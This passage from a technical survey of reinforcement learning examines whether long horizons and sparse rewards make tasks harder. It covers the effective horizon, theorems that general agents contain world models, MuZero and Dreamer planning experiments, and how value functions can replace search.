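GORP produces a fixed list of actions, which is useless if the same actions can lead to different places. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to such tasks. They scale rewards so that the total is at most 1, and write Δ_k for the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the next best, as judged by k steps of lookahead followed by random play. The stochastic effective horizon is the minimum over k of

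k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

counting only values of k for which choosing actions this way is optimal. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 1/8, it is 1 + log₄64 = 4.

Their algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from the current state and action, because it can't revisit exactly the same state repeatedly to average the results. If k is more than 1, it then works backward through k − 1 steps, assuming the best next action at each. It keeps the resulting policy for the current step and moves on to the next.

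The researchers made the BRIDGE tasks unpredictable by adding a 25 percent chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of the tasks, an agent that chose each action as if all its later actions would be random still earned at least 95 percent of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, the deep Q-network 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the tasks that both deep learning algorithms solved, and none that both failed to solve. On the tasks that SQIRL and PPO both solved, the amounts of practice they needed had a correlation of 0.83.

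The researchers helped SQIRL by tuning k and m separately for each task, and they present it as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement. But they never let k exceed 5, so its successes show that shallow lookahead during training is enough for many unpredictable tasks too.

### Does length itself make learning harder?

GORP and the standard deep learning algorithms explore largely at random. Theorists have also studied how much practice an algorithm needs to learn long tasks when it explores as efficiently as possible. To compare tasks of different lengths, they limit the total reward per attempt to 1 and count attempts, not steps.

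In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts an agent needs must grow in proportion to the length of the task. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), with an algorithm that needs a number of attempts that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length. This is possible partly because the rules are the same at every step, so a long attempt provides more observations of the same states. The algorithm can also reuse those observations to simulate how other policies would have done.

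That algorithm takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one. With S states and A actions, it comes within ε of the best return after about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

attempts, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is what a task with only one step would need, so for high accuracy a long task takes hardly more attempts than a short one.

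Later work removed even the logarithmic dependence on length. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, used an efficient algorithm that depended much more heavily on the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, then reduced the total return lost over K attempts to about √(SAK) + S⁸A³. For large K, this matches the best possible result for one-step tasks. The second term is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for the treasure grid's 128 states and four actions, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical guarantee.

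These results are consistent with the exponential worst case. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, S grows exponentially with the length of the task. The theorems help when the same states keep coming up. They also require the rules to stay the same throughout an attempt. If the rules can change from step to step, the amount of experience needed must grow with the length of the task.

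A combination lock shows how much the method of exploration matters. Suppose the lock has 50 stages with two actions each, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. If the agent has 50 steps per attempt and earns a reward only for opening the lock, random play succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) attempts, and the effective horizon is about 50. But according to a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues cite, an algorithm that deliberately tries untested actions needs at most 5,000 steps (50 stages × 2 actions × 50 steps per attempt). Both methods produce the same kind of policy, a table with 50 entries.

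### When length and delay are costly

Common algorithms can struggle with long tasks even when they don't need to explore. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four difficult tasks, and all four methods failed completely at a task with eight cubes to pick up and place. Using networks with up to 591 million parameters did not fix the problem, but methods that shortened the horizon improved results substantially.

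Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the way such algorithms learn values. Each state's estimate is trained to match an estimate for the next state, so errors build up from one state to the next. They tested this on combination locks with 256 to 4,096 stages, using data that covered all the right actions. A deep Q-network that updated its estimates from 64 steps ahead held up better on longer locks than one that used the next step, although both had the same values to learn. Longer locks made training harder, but opening one still takes only one remembered action per stage.

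Delaying rewards can also make a task harder to learn, depending on what the algorithm would otherwise learn from each step's reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for learning from final totals in a broad class of tasks. It also constructs tasks with only two steps in which the reward depends on d features. About d² attempts are enough for a given accuracy if the algorithm sees a reward after each step, but the number grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total. The rules of these tasks are known in advance, so the difficulty is in working out the reward.

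*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, seeing only the total reward multiplies the data needed by one extra factor of the horizon. If the final result is instead a pass or fail mark, and an attempt passes only when every step succeeds, the data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of language-model training, cautions that the noise in learning from one final reward doesn't grow by a fixed rule as tasks get longer, because it also depends on the model's behavior and on the baseline used to judge each result.

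### What the effective horizon leaves out

The effective horizon measures how hard it is to find a good policy in training, not how deeply the finished policy searches. GORP does all of its lookahead during training and produces a list of T actions. Carrying out that list involves no lookahead, even when H equals T.

The measure also does not account for generalization, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. A network that learns to open one door may open similar doors without more practice, but GORP has to work out each action separately. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related effect, in which training an agent to reach nearby goals also makes it better at reaching distant ones. Where this happens, H can overstate how hard a long task is to learn.

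Leaving out generalization can also make a task look easier than it is. Random play wins the one-player hash game half the time, so with ten turns and a fixed starting string, GORP typically needs only one step of lookahead and one rollout per letter. H is then 1, and 200 turns of practice are enough to find ten letters that win. But from another starting string, those letters are no better than random ones. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues handle varied starting states by assuming that a network can learn to predict the values of actions, but a hash function is designed to make that infeasible.

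## Do multi-step goals and sparse rewards make a network learn a model of its world?

PPO solved many of the BRIDGE tasks without an explicit world model. The network it trains could still contain an implicit one, which it would need for internal search. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need such models. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem supposedly showing that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents can do without one, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the 1970 theorem proves little, since its "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every situation. They prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals.

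### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In this setting, the world has a finite number of states and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

The agent receives a goal rather than a reward. The goal may be to reach one state and later another, or it may offer a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 45 percent of the time.

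The proof uses either-or goals to find out what the agent treats as likely. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time the agent pushes it, and the agent can always come back and push again. The agent can meet its goal in two ways:

- step left first, and then have the door open at most k times in 10 pushes;
- step right first, and then have the door open more than k times in 10 pushes.

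The first step commits the agent to one of the two. The chance of at most 2 openings is 38 percent and the chance of at most 3 is 65 percent, so the best agent steps right when k = 2 and left when k = 3. An observer who sees the agent switch at k = 3 can estimate the probability as about 3/10. If the failure rate can be as high as 0.5, the agent could switch at any k from 2 to 4, so the estimate is less certain.

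Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model. If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at a depth of n = 51 and 0.0105 at n = 5,001. Each push takes two subgoals, so these depths correspond to 25 and 2,500 pushes. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. For example, an agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit of 0.105 at n = 451.

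The agent may still model rare outcomes poorly. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error limit at n = 51 is 0.021, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible. When outcomes are deterministic, P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero. The agent then only has to choose possible goals over impossible ones.

A second theorem shows that goals with a single immediate step don't have this effect. An agent can pursue them optimally if it knows which action is most likely to reach the target on the next move, even if it doesn't know the probability of success. Every choice would be optimal if all actions had the same effects, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

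Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and the researchers then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 with goals based on a depth of 10, and it only fell to 0.155 at a depth of 600. Agents trained on 10,000 steps gave an average error of 0.031 at depths of 200 or more. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

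However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but not that model-free training produces one.

### Having a world model without planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a world model. They acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt recovers a causal model from an agent's behavior but leaves open whether and how the agent represents that model internally.

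Suppose an agent chose its actions from a very large table that listed the best first step for each of the either-or goals. An observer could work out the world's probabilities by comparing entries, so the table would contain a world model. But the agent would look up one entry at a time and never predict anything, so it would meet none of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. To find out whether a network predicts outcomes when it acts, researchers have to look inside it, as they did when they found a transition model in a Sokoban network.

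The goals in the proof also require much less planning than their depth suggests. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, noticed that the goals have no deadline. After its first step, the agent can move at random and still complete all its pushes eventually. Its only real decision is the first, when it must judge which result is more likely. A goal with 5,001 subgoals may take many thousands of steps, but the agent needs only a short probability calculation to choose well. Random play made goal-reaching tasks with generous time limits easy for GORP for much the same reason.

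Cifuentes used this observation to extend the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. The theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing, provided that success depends on the true states. Such an agent must still know the odds of each outcome, even though it doesn't need to know where it is. If success depended only on what the agent observed, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing those odds. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might fail if agents had to balance success against speed, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

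The theorem extends to agents that choose partly at random, but only when δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about the world.

### Many goals and one long task

Most of the tasks discussed so far have one goal, while the theorem assumes competence at a great many. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the proof needs on the order of m × A × S² goals, rather than every goal of depth n. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and m the number of times the agent tries each action. For the 20-state world with 25 tries, this comes to about 50,000 goals.

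An agent with a single goal can get by with much less knowledge. To open a combination lock, it has to learn the right action at each stage, but not what the wrong actions do.

The theorem also leaves out tasks with irreversible actions, which are one of the main reasons to expect planning. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true in Sokoban, or in the treasure grid, where the agent can't put the key back.

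Nayebi proved a version that only requires an agent to do well on average over the test goals. The error limit then has one part that shrinks as the number of tries grows and another, proportional to the average failure rate, that doesn't. Greater depth can't fully make up for failures, because the agent can be wrong about the parts of the world where it fails.

Nayebi also showed what an agent has to remember when it can't see the whole state. If two histories look the same at present but call for opposite choices, an agent that stores them identically will choose wrongly in at least one case. But no theorem can show that an agent keeps track of differences that its goals never test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents that follow instructions in ordinary language must have partial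 world models, which cover the situations and actions that matter for carrying out those instructions. In tabletop robot tasks, search with partial models considered fewer options and earned more reward than search with full ones.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic agents don't meet the original assumption. They consider agents without memory, which choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is even slightly worse than optimal, then for any δ below 1, there is some deep goal at which its failure rate exceeds δ. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that is 99 percent as likely as the best agent to complete each subgoal is only about 37 percent as likely to complete 100 in a row. Greater depth makes up for a high failure rate in the formula, but an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate fixed as depth increases.

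Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, meaning one particular result of one action in one state. The agent only has to do well on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For δ below 0.5, the error is then at most

1/(2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P)/(1−2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new limit is 0.043 at n = 51, less than half the original limit of 0.105. At n = 5,001 it is 0.031, about three times the original limit, because its second term doesn't shrink with n. The new result is therefore most useful for agents that rarely fail at goals of moderate depth.

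However, the researchers can certify a transition only if they know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. They can use the method to check an agent in a simulator, but not to learn about a world that only the agent understands. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false world model in which the same behavior looks competent. Behavior alone therefore can't show whether poor performance comes from a wrong model or from bad planning.

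The researchers illustrated this with an agent in a maze with 625 states. The agent had an incomplete model from random exploration and planned its routes with a standard search program. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. An agent can thus complete a long task if its model is accurate for the few transitions that the task depends on, even if the model is wrong about much of the rest of the agent's world.

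### What a pass or fail mark can teach

These theorems describe what a finished agent must know, however it was trained. They don't mention reward, so they give no reason to think that making reward rarer would produce a world model. If anything, rare reward gives training less to learn from. When an attempt succeeds with probability q, a pass or fail mark carries

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q)

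bits of information. This is 1 bit when q is one half, which is the most it can be. It is 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and about 0.00002 bits when one in a million does.

A world model can require far more than that. Suppose a world has 128 states and four actions, like the treasure grid, but the next state for each state and action is fixed and follows no pattern. A table of these outcomes has 512 entries of 7 bits each, or 3,584 bits. A network would need at least 3,584 attempts to get that much information from pass or fail marks, and more than 44,000 if one attempt in a hundred succeeded. A list of 20 moves that reaches the treasure from a fixed start takes only 40 bits. A network that has learned the list can earn the full reward, and earns nothing more by learning how the rest of the world works. The real grid has simple rules, so a model of it could be much shorter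 than 3,584 bits, but the network still doesn't need one to earn the full reward.

Before the first success, the marks are all the same. In REINFORCE, a basic model-free method, the change to the network's weights after an attempt is proportional to

G × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where G is the return and the sum is the direction that makes the actions taken more likely. If G is 0, the weights don't change, whatever the agent saw along the way. Methods that learn values do change the weights, but they only learn to predict a return of 0 everywhere.

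The one-bit limit applies only to the mark. A successful attempt is a record of many states and actions, and the update uses all of them, so a single success can change a network considerably. Even in a failed attempt, the agent sees the result of every action, which provides up to 7 bits of information per step in the patternless world. Training on reward alone doesn't use this information until some reward arrives. Methods such as Dreamer, which also train the network to predict what it will see next, can learn from failures too. Their world model comes from the prediction training, not from the sparse reward.

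### Predictions learned from reward alone

Training for reward can still produce a predictive model if the agent needs one to earn that reward. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained an agent to move a simulated cart so that a hanging pole swings up and stays balanced. At each step, the agent saw the real cart and pole with a certain probability. Otherwise, it saw the output of a second network, whose inputs were the previous observation and the last action. The researchers adjusted both networks only to increase reward, and never trained the second to make correct predictions.

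The agent could still do the task when it saw the real cart 10 percent of the time, and at 5 percent it succeeded in about half of its attempts. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, using it as a simulator, and then tried them on the real cart. Some of these policies swung the pole up and balanced it for a short time. The most useful simulators came from agents that had seen the real cart only about 3 to 5 percent of the time. Agents that saw it frequently didn't need a model and never learned one.

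The models were accurate only where the task required it. They mainly captured how the pole swings up, because balancing it near the top takes little accuracy. In one model, the pole balanced at a slant. Freeman and colleagues explain this with the simpler task of balancing a pole that starts upright. If one makes up the numbers that describe how the pole moves and designs controls to balance that imaginary pole, the same controls also balance the real one for a wide range of made-up numbers. An agent can therefore succeed at a single task with a badly wrong model, which is why the theorems need many goals.

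The agent in this experiment earned reward throughout the attempt for keeping the cart near the center and the pole upright, so the reward wasn't sparse. The researchers also gave the agent a separate network whose output replaced missing observations, so training only had to teach that network to predict. The agent needed a model because observations were missing. An agent that sees the whole treasure grid at every step has no such gaps to fill, however rarely it is rewarded.

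## Does planning help more as tasks get longer?

Engineers can test whether planning with a world model helps an agent, which the theorems about world models don't establish. They can build a world model and a planner into an agent, then remove parts of the planning. If long tasks require planning, agents that plan should have a growing advantage over the others as tasks get longer. It also matters whether they plan during training or while they act.

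### How MuZero searches

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches ahead in games without being given a model of how they work. It has three learned parts. The first turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a value. The model only has to get the rewards, values and moves right, so it doesn't need to predict what the next board or screen looks like.

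Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found for the action so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all actions at that point, and c is about 1.25. After 16 tries, an action with P = 0.9 that the search has tried 15 times gets a bonus of 0.28 added to Q. An action with P = 0.1 gets almost the same bonus, 0.25, after a single try. The search therefore mostly tries actions the policy already favors. When a simulation reaches an untried action, it adds that action to the tree and uses the value estimate there to update the averages along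 the path.

MuZero's search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero then favors the moves that the search tried most, and training adjusts its policy to match how often the search tried each move.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. More search time helped much more in Go than in Atari, where the gains were slight and stopped at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played Atari well when it followed its policy without searching, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned the benefits of search. But search did matter during training. A similar network trained on Ms. Pacman with a model-free method and no search learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

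### Taking the search away

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) worked out where search matters in MuZero by switching it off in different places. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). In the table, 0 percent is the score of an untrained network and 100 percent is the score of full MuZero.

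| Variant | Search sets the policy's training targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between One-Step, the weakest variant, and full MuZero. It gives the policy better targets and leads the agent into more useful situations. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go benefited more from the better targets, while the other five tasks benefited more from the situations the agent reached. One-Step still uses the model to look one step ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how a fully model-free agent would perform.

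Search at test time strongly improved performance only in Acrobot and 9×9 Go, and task length doesn't explain why. A game of 9×9 Go usually takes fewer than 100 moves, while an Atari game can last thousands of steps. Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the agent must swing upright, lasts 1,000 steps in its standard form, but so do Cheetah and Humanoid, which didn't gain strongly from search.

Deep search was mostly unnecessary in training too. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the policy still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can account for later consequences because it ends with a value estimate. Deeper trees improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but reduced it in Minipacman.

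More search at test time could also lower scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the real game, which eliminates model errors, raised scores by only about 2 points. Performance collapsed when the search tried all actions equally instead of favoring the policy's choices, even with the real game as its model. The value estimates were unreliable for actions the agent rarely took, and this kind of search tried those actions often.

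Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test tasks, perhaps including Sokoban, don't require much sophisticated reasoning. The eight tasks also differ in many ways besides length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

### Why looking further ahead can make plans worse

A planner that looks further ahead relies on more predictions. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can compound. Hamrick and colleagues cite *When to Trust Your Model*, a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, as evidence that long imagined rollouts can hurt performance for this reason. Janner's method starts many short rollouts from states the agent has visited. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how far to plan from each state, based on how quickly the model's errors add up there.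 It learned more efficiently than agents using model-free or other model-based methods.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the problem as a form of overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Suppose an agent estimates the rules of its world from limited data and then follows whichever policy would be best if the estimates were right. If only immediate reward counts, the only candidate is the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward. With a longer horizon, more policies could turn out to be best, so a bad one is more likely to look best by chance.

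Let H = 1/(1−γ) be the horizon on which the task judges the agent, and let h be the horizon it uses for planning, calculated in the same way from a smaller discount factor. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the result of Jiang and colleagues limits the return that the agent loses:

loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h²ε

ε = √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is how many times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at horizon h. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as h grows. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the square of h.

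For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, H = 100, δ = 0.05 and Π at its maximum of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the limit is lowest at h = 1/(4ε).

| Samples of each action in each state | Planning horizon with the lowest limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 19 |
| 250,000 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 |

Planning twice as far ahead takes about four times as much data. However, the upper limit on loss is very loose. With 10,000 samples it is 95 out of a possible 100, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not how far a real agent should plan.

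Experiments showed the same pattern with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and gave agents 5 to 50 short attempts to learn from. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but averaged less than about 0.65. That is a horizon of under 3 steps, compared with 100 steps for the true discount factor.

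Searching too deep can hurt even with a perfect model if the agent has limited time to search. In RockSample, a benchmark task whose attempts last hundreds of steps, Jiang and colleagues gave a tree search an accurate simulator and tried depths of up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always did best, and that depth grew as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari find that how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning over a short horizon depends on the structure of the task's rewards and transitions.

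Planning can in principle be more valuable in a longer task, but it can also be harder to do well. An agent with a fixed amount of data may have to plan over a smaller fraction of a longer task.

### What MuZero's model can predict

MuZero's model makes errors of this kind. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but got steadily worse over 5 to 10 steps, even for actions the agent would usually take.

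The model's errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also poorly predicted how well the better policies that the same agents learned later would do. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that it will do badly.

He and colleagues then had the models search without help from the learned policy or value function. This worked to some extent in the pole task, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search again, it did better than the policy alone in the pole task and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout it didn't beat the policy at all. The policy seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

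Full MuZero, which also uses its value function, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training on these three tasks. Search at decision time helped more here than in most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues studied. Some of this benefit may come from the value function rather than the model's predictions.

### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

If long plans are unreliable, an agent can use its model for short stretches of practice instead. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) took this approach with DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer learns a world model from experience and uses it to generate imagined experience. An actor network learns from the imagined experience which actions to take, and a critic network learns to estimate their long-term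 value. When Dreamer plays the real game, it samples each action from the actor without looking ahead.

Hafner and colleagues' hardest test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a large, randomly generated world. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find one. The agent has to gather materials and make a series of tools, and it earns a reward the first time it obtains each of 12 items, the last of which is a diamond. An attempt can last 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of training, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. None of the other methods they tested found any, although several got as far as making an iron pickaxe.

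Dreamer imagines only 16 steps at a time, which is less than a second of play. It can still learn much longer behavior because its critic estimates the reward that will come after the sixteenth step. Suppose an agent in the treasure grid has found the treasure once and imagines only five moves at a time. It first learns the values of states up to five moves from the treasure. It can then learn the values of states up to ten moves away by imagining moves that end in the states it has already learned about. After two more rounds, the learned values reach the start, 20 moves away.

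Even with the critic, Dreamer couldn't have learned to start gathering wood from the diamond reward alone. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 20 minutes away counts for about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. Dreamer also needed the rewards for the items that come before the diamond.

Imagined practice may not be the only reason Dreamer did better than model-free agents. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals shaped the world model's features, which the actor and critic use. Performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing what the agent sees, and much less on those from predicting reward and value. A world model can therefore help an agent by teaching it useful features, even apart from planning.

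A later version, Dreamer 4, separates these two benefits more clearly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it practice in the game. They first taught it to predict the videos, then to copy the players' actions, and finally to improve by practicing inside its world model. Copying worked better for a network that had learned to predict the videos than for one that started from scratch or from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images. Practice inside the world model then raised success rates further, and helped more with the harder items.

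The harder items also come later in the game, so this result gives some support to the idea that planning in training matters more for longer tasks. But those items take more skill as well as more time. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of its attempts, compared with 11 percent for the Gemma-based agent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. During tests, it also followed a fixed list of subtasks, so it didn't have to work out their order.

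Murphy compares this recipe to the training of language models, which also learn from a lot of human data before reinforcement learning. In a language model, however, the same network is both the policy and the world model.

### Short and long versions of the same tasks

A more direct test is to give the same agents shorter and longer versions of a task. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this with three kinds of simulated robot task: walking through a maze, moving cubes, and solving a puzzle by pressing buttons. The hardest long versions take 700 to 3,000 steps. All the agents learned from fixed datasets, mostly of 100 million steps.

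The comparison includes SHARSA, a model-free method that splits control between a higher-level and a lower-level policy, and F-MPC, which uses a world model to plan while it acts. MAC, the new method, uses a similar model during training to simulate up to 100 steps ahead. When it acts, it generates 32 candidate sequences for its next ten actions and chooses the one with the highest estimated value, without simulating their outcomes.

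| Task | SHARSA (model-free) | F-MPC (plans while acting) | MAC (plans in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 95% | 18% | 36% |
| Giant maze | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 cubes | 95% | 37% | 100% |
| 8 cubes | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| 4×5 puzzle | 91% | 0% | 99% |

As the tasks got longer, MAC's lead over the model-free method grew from 5 to 11 points on the cubes and from 0 to 8 points on the puzzles. In the mazes, the model-free method was far ahead at both lengths. Park and colleagues think this is because a walking robot's feet keep hitting and leaving the ground, which makes its movements hard to predict. Whether planning helped thus depended more on how predictable the task was than on its length.

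F-MPC failed completely at all three long tasks, but it was also weak at the short ones, so task length can't fully explain its failures. The comparison with MAC also doesn't isolate the effect of when planning happens, because F-MPC scores its plans by how well the behavior in the dataset turned out, while MAC learns values for its own improving policy.

MAC's success with longer tasks depends on making fewer predictions in a row. Its model predicts the result of ten actions at once, so it needs only ten predictions to simulate 100 steps. When Park and colleagues made the model predict one step at a time, MAC could still partly solve the two-cube task but not the eight-cube task. Predicting the result of too many actions at once also hurt performance, because such predictions are harder to learn.

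These tasks don't isolate length either. Eight cubes take longer to move than two, but they can also be arranged in many more ways.

### Planning to learn and planning to act

An agent that plans during training can store what it learns from each short lookahead in its policy and value function and build on it in the next, so it can learn a long task without ever simulating it from start to finish. An agent that plans only while acting has to plan afresh at each move. It also has to rely on its model for the full length of the plan, unless it has a good value function to estimate the return beyond a short lookahead.

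Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search at decision time helps in situations that training hasn't covered, where it should be most useful. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to about 125 simulations per move, but made performance worse beyond that. Search with a perfect model helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new mazes. A good model was not enough when the policy and value function guiding the search didn't fit the new maze.

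An agent may therefore need planning to learn a long task but not to carry it out. However, these experiments only remove the search that engineers wrote. A MuZero policy that plays well without tree search could have learned to do some search inside its own layers.

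## What can take the place of search when an agent acts?

An agent that doesn't search still needs a way to account for distant consequences. A value function can do this by summarizing the future of each state in one number, so the agent only has to compare its next moves. Skills can do it by covering many steps with one decision.

### Exact values make search unnecessary

The earlier equations for V\* and Q\*, for tasks in which each action has one certain outcome, combine into a single equation that we can substitute into itself:

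V\*(s₀) = max over a₀ of [ r₀ + γV\*(s₁) ]

V\*(s₀) = max over a₀, a₁ of [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V\*(s₂) ]

and so on for any number of steps. Every version gives the same best first action, so an agent with exact values gains nothing by looking more than one step ahead. If outcomes are uncertain, averages over the possible next states replace the single values, and the argument still works.

On the treasure grid with γ = 0.9, a square d moves from the treasure has a value of 0.9ᵈ. The start is 20 moves from the treasure, so a step toward the key leads to a value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, and a step away from it leads to 0.9²¹, or about 0.109. The agent only has to pick the larger value and doesn't need to search 20 moves ahead.

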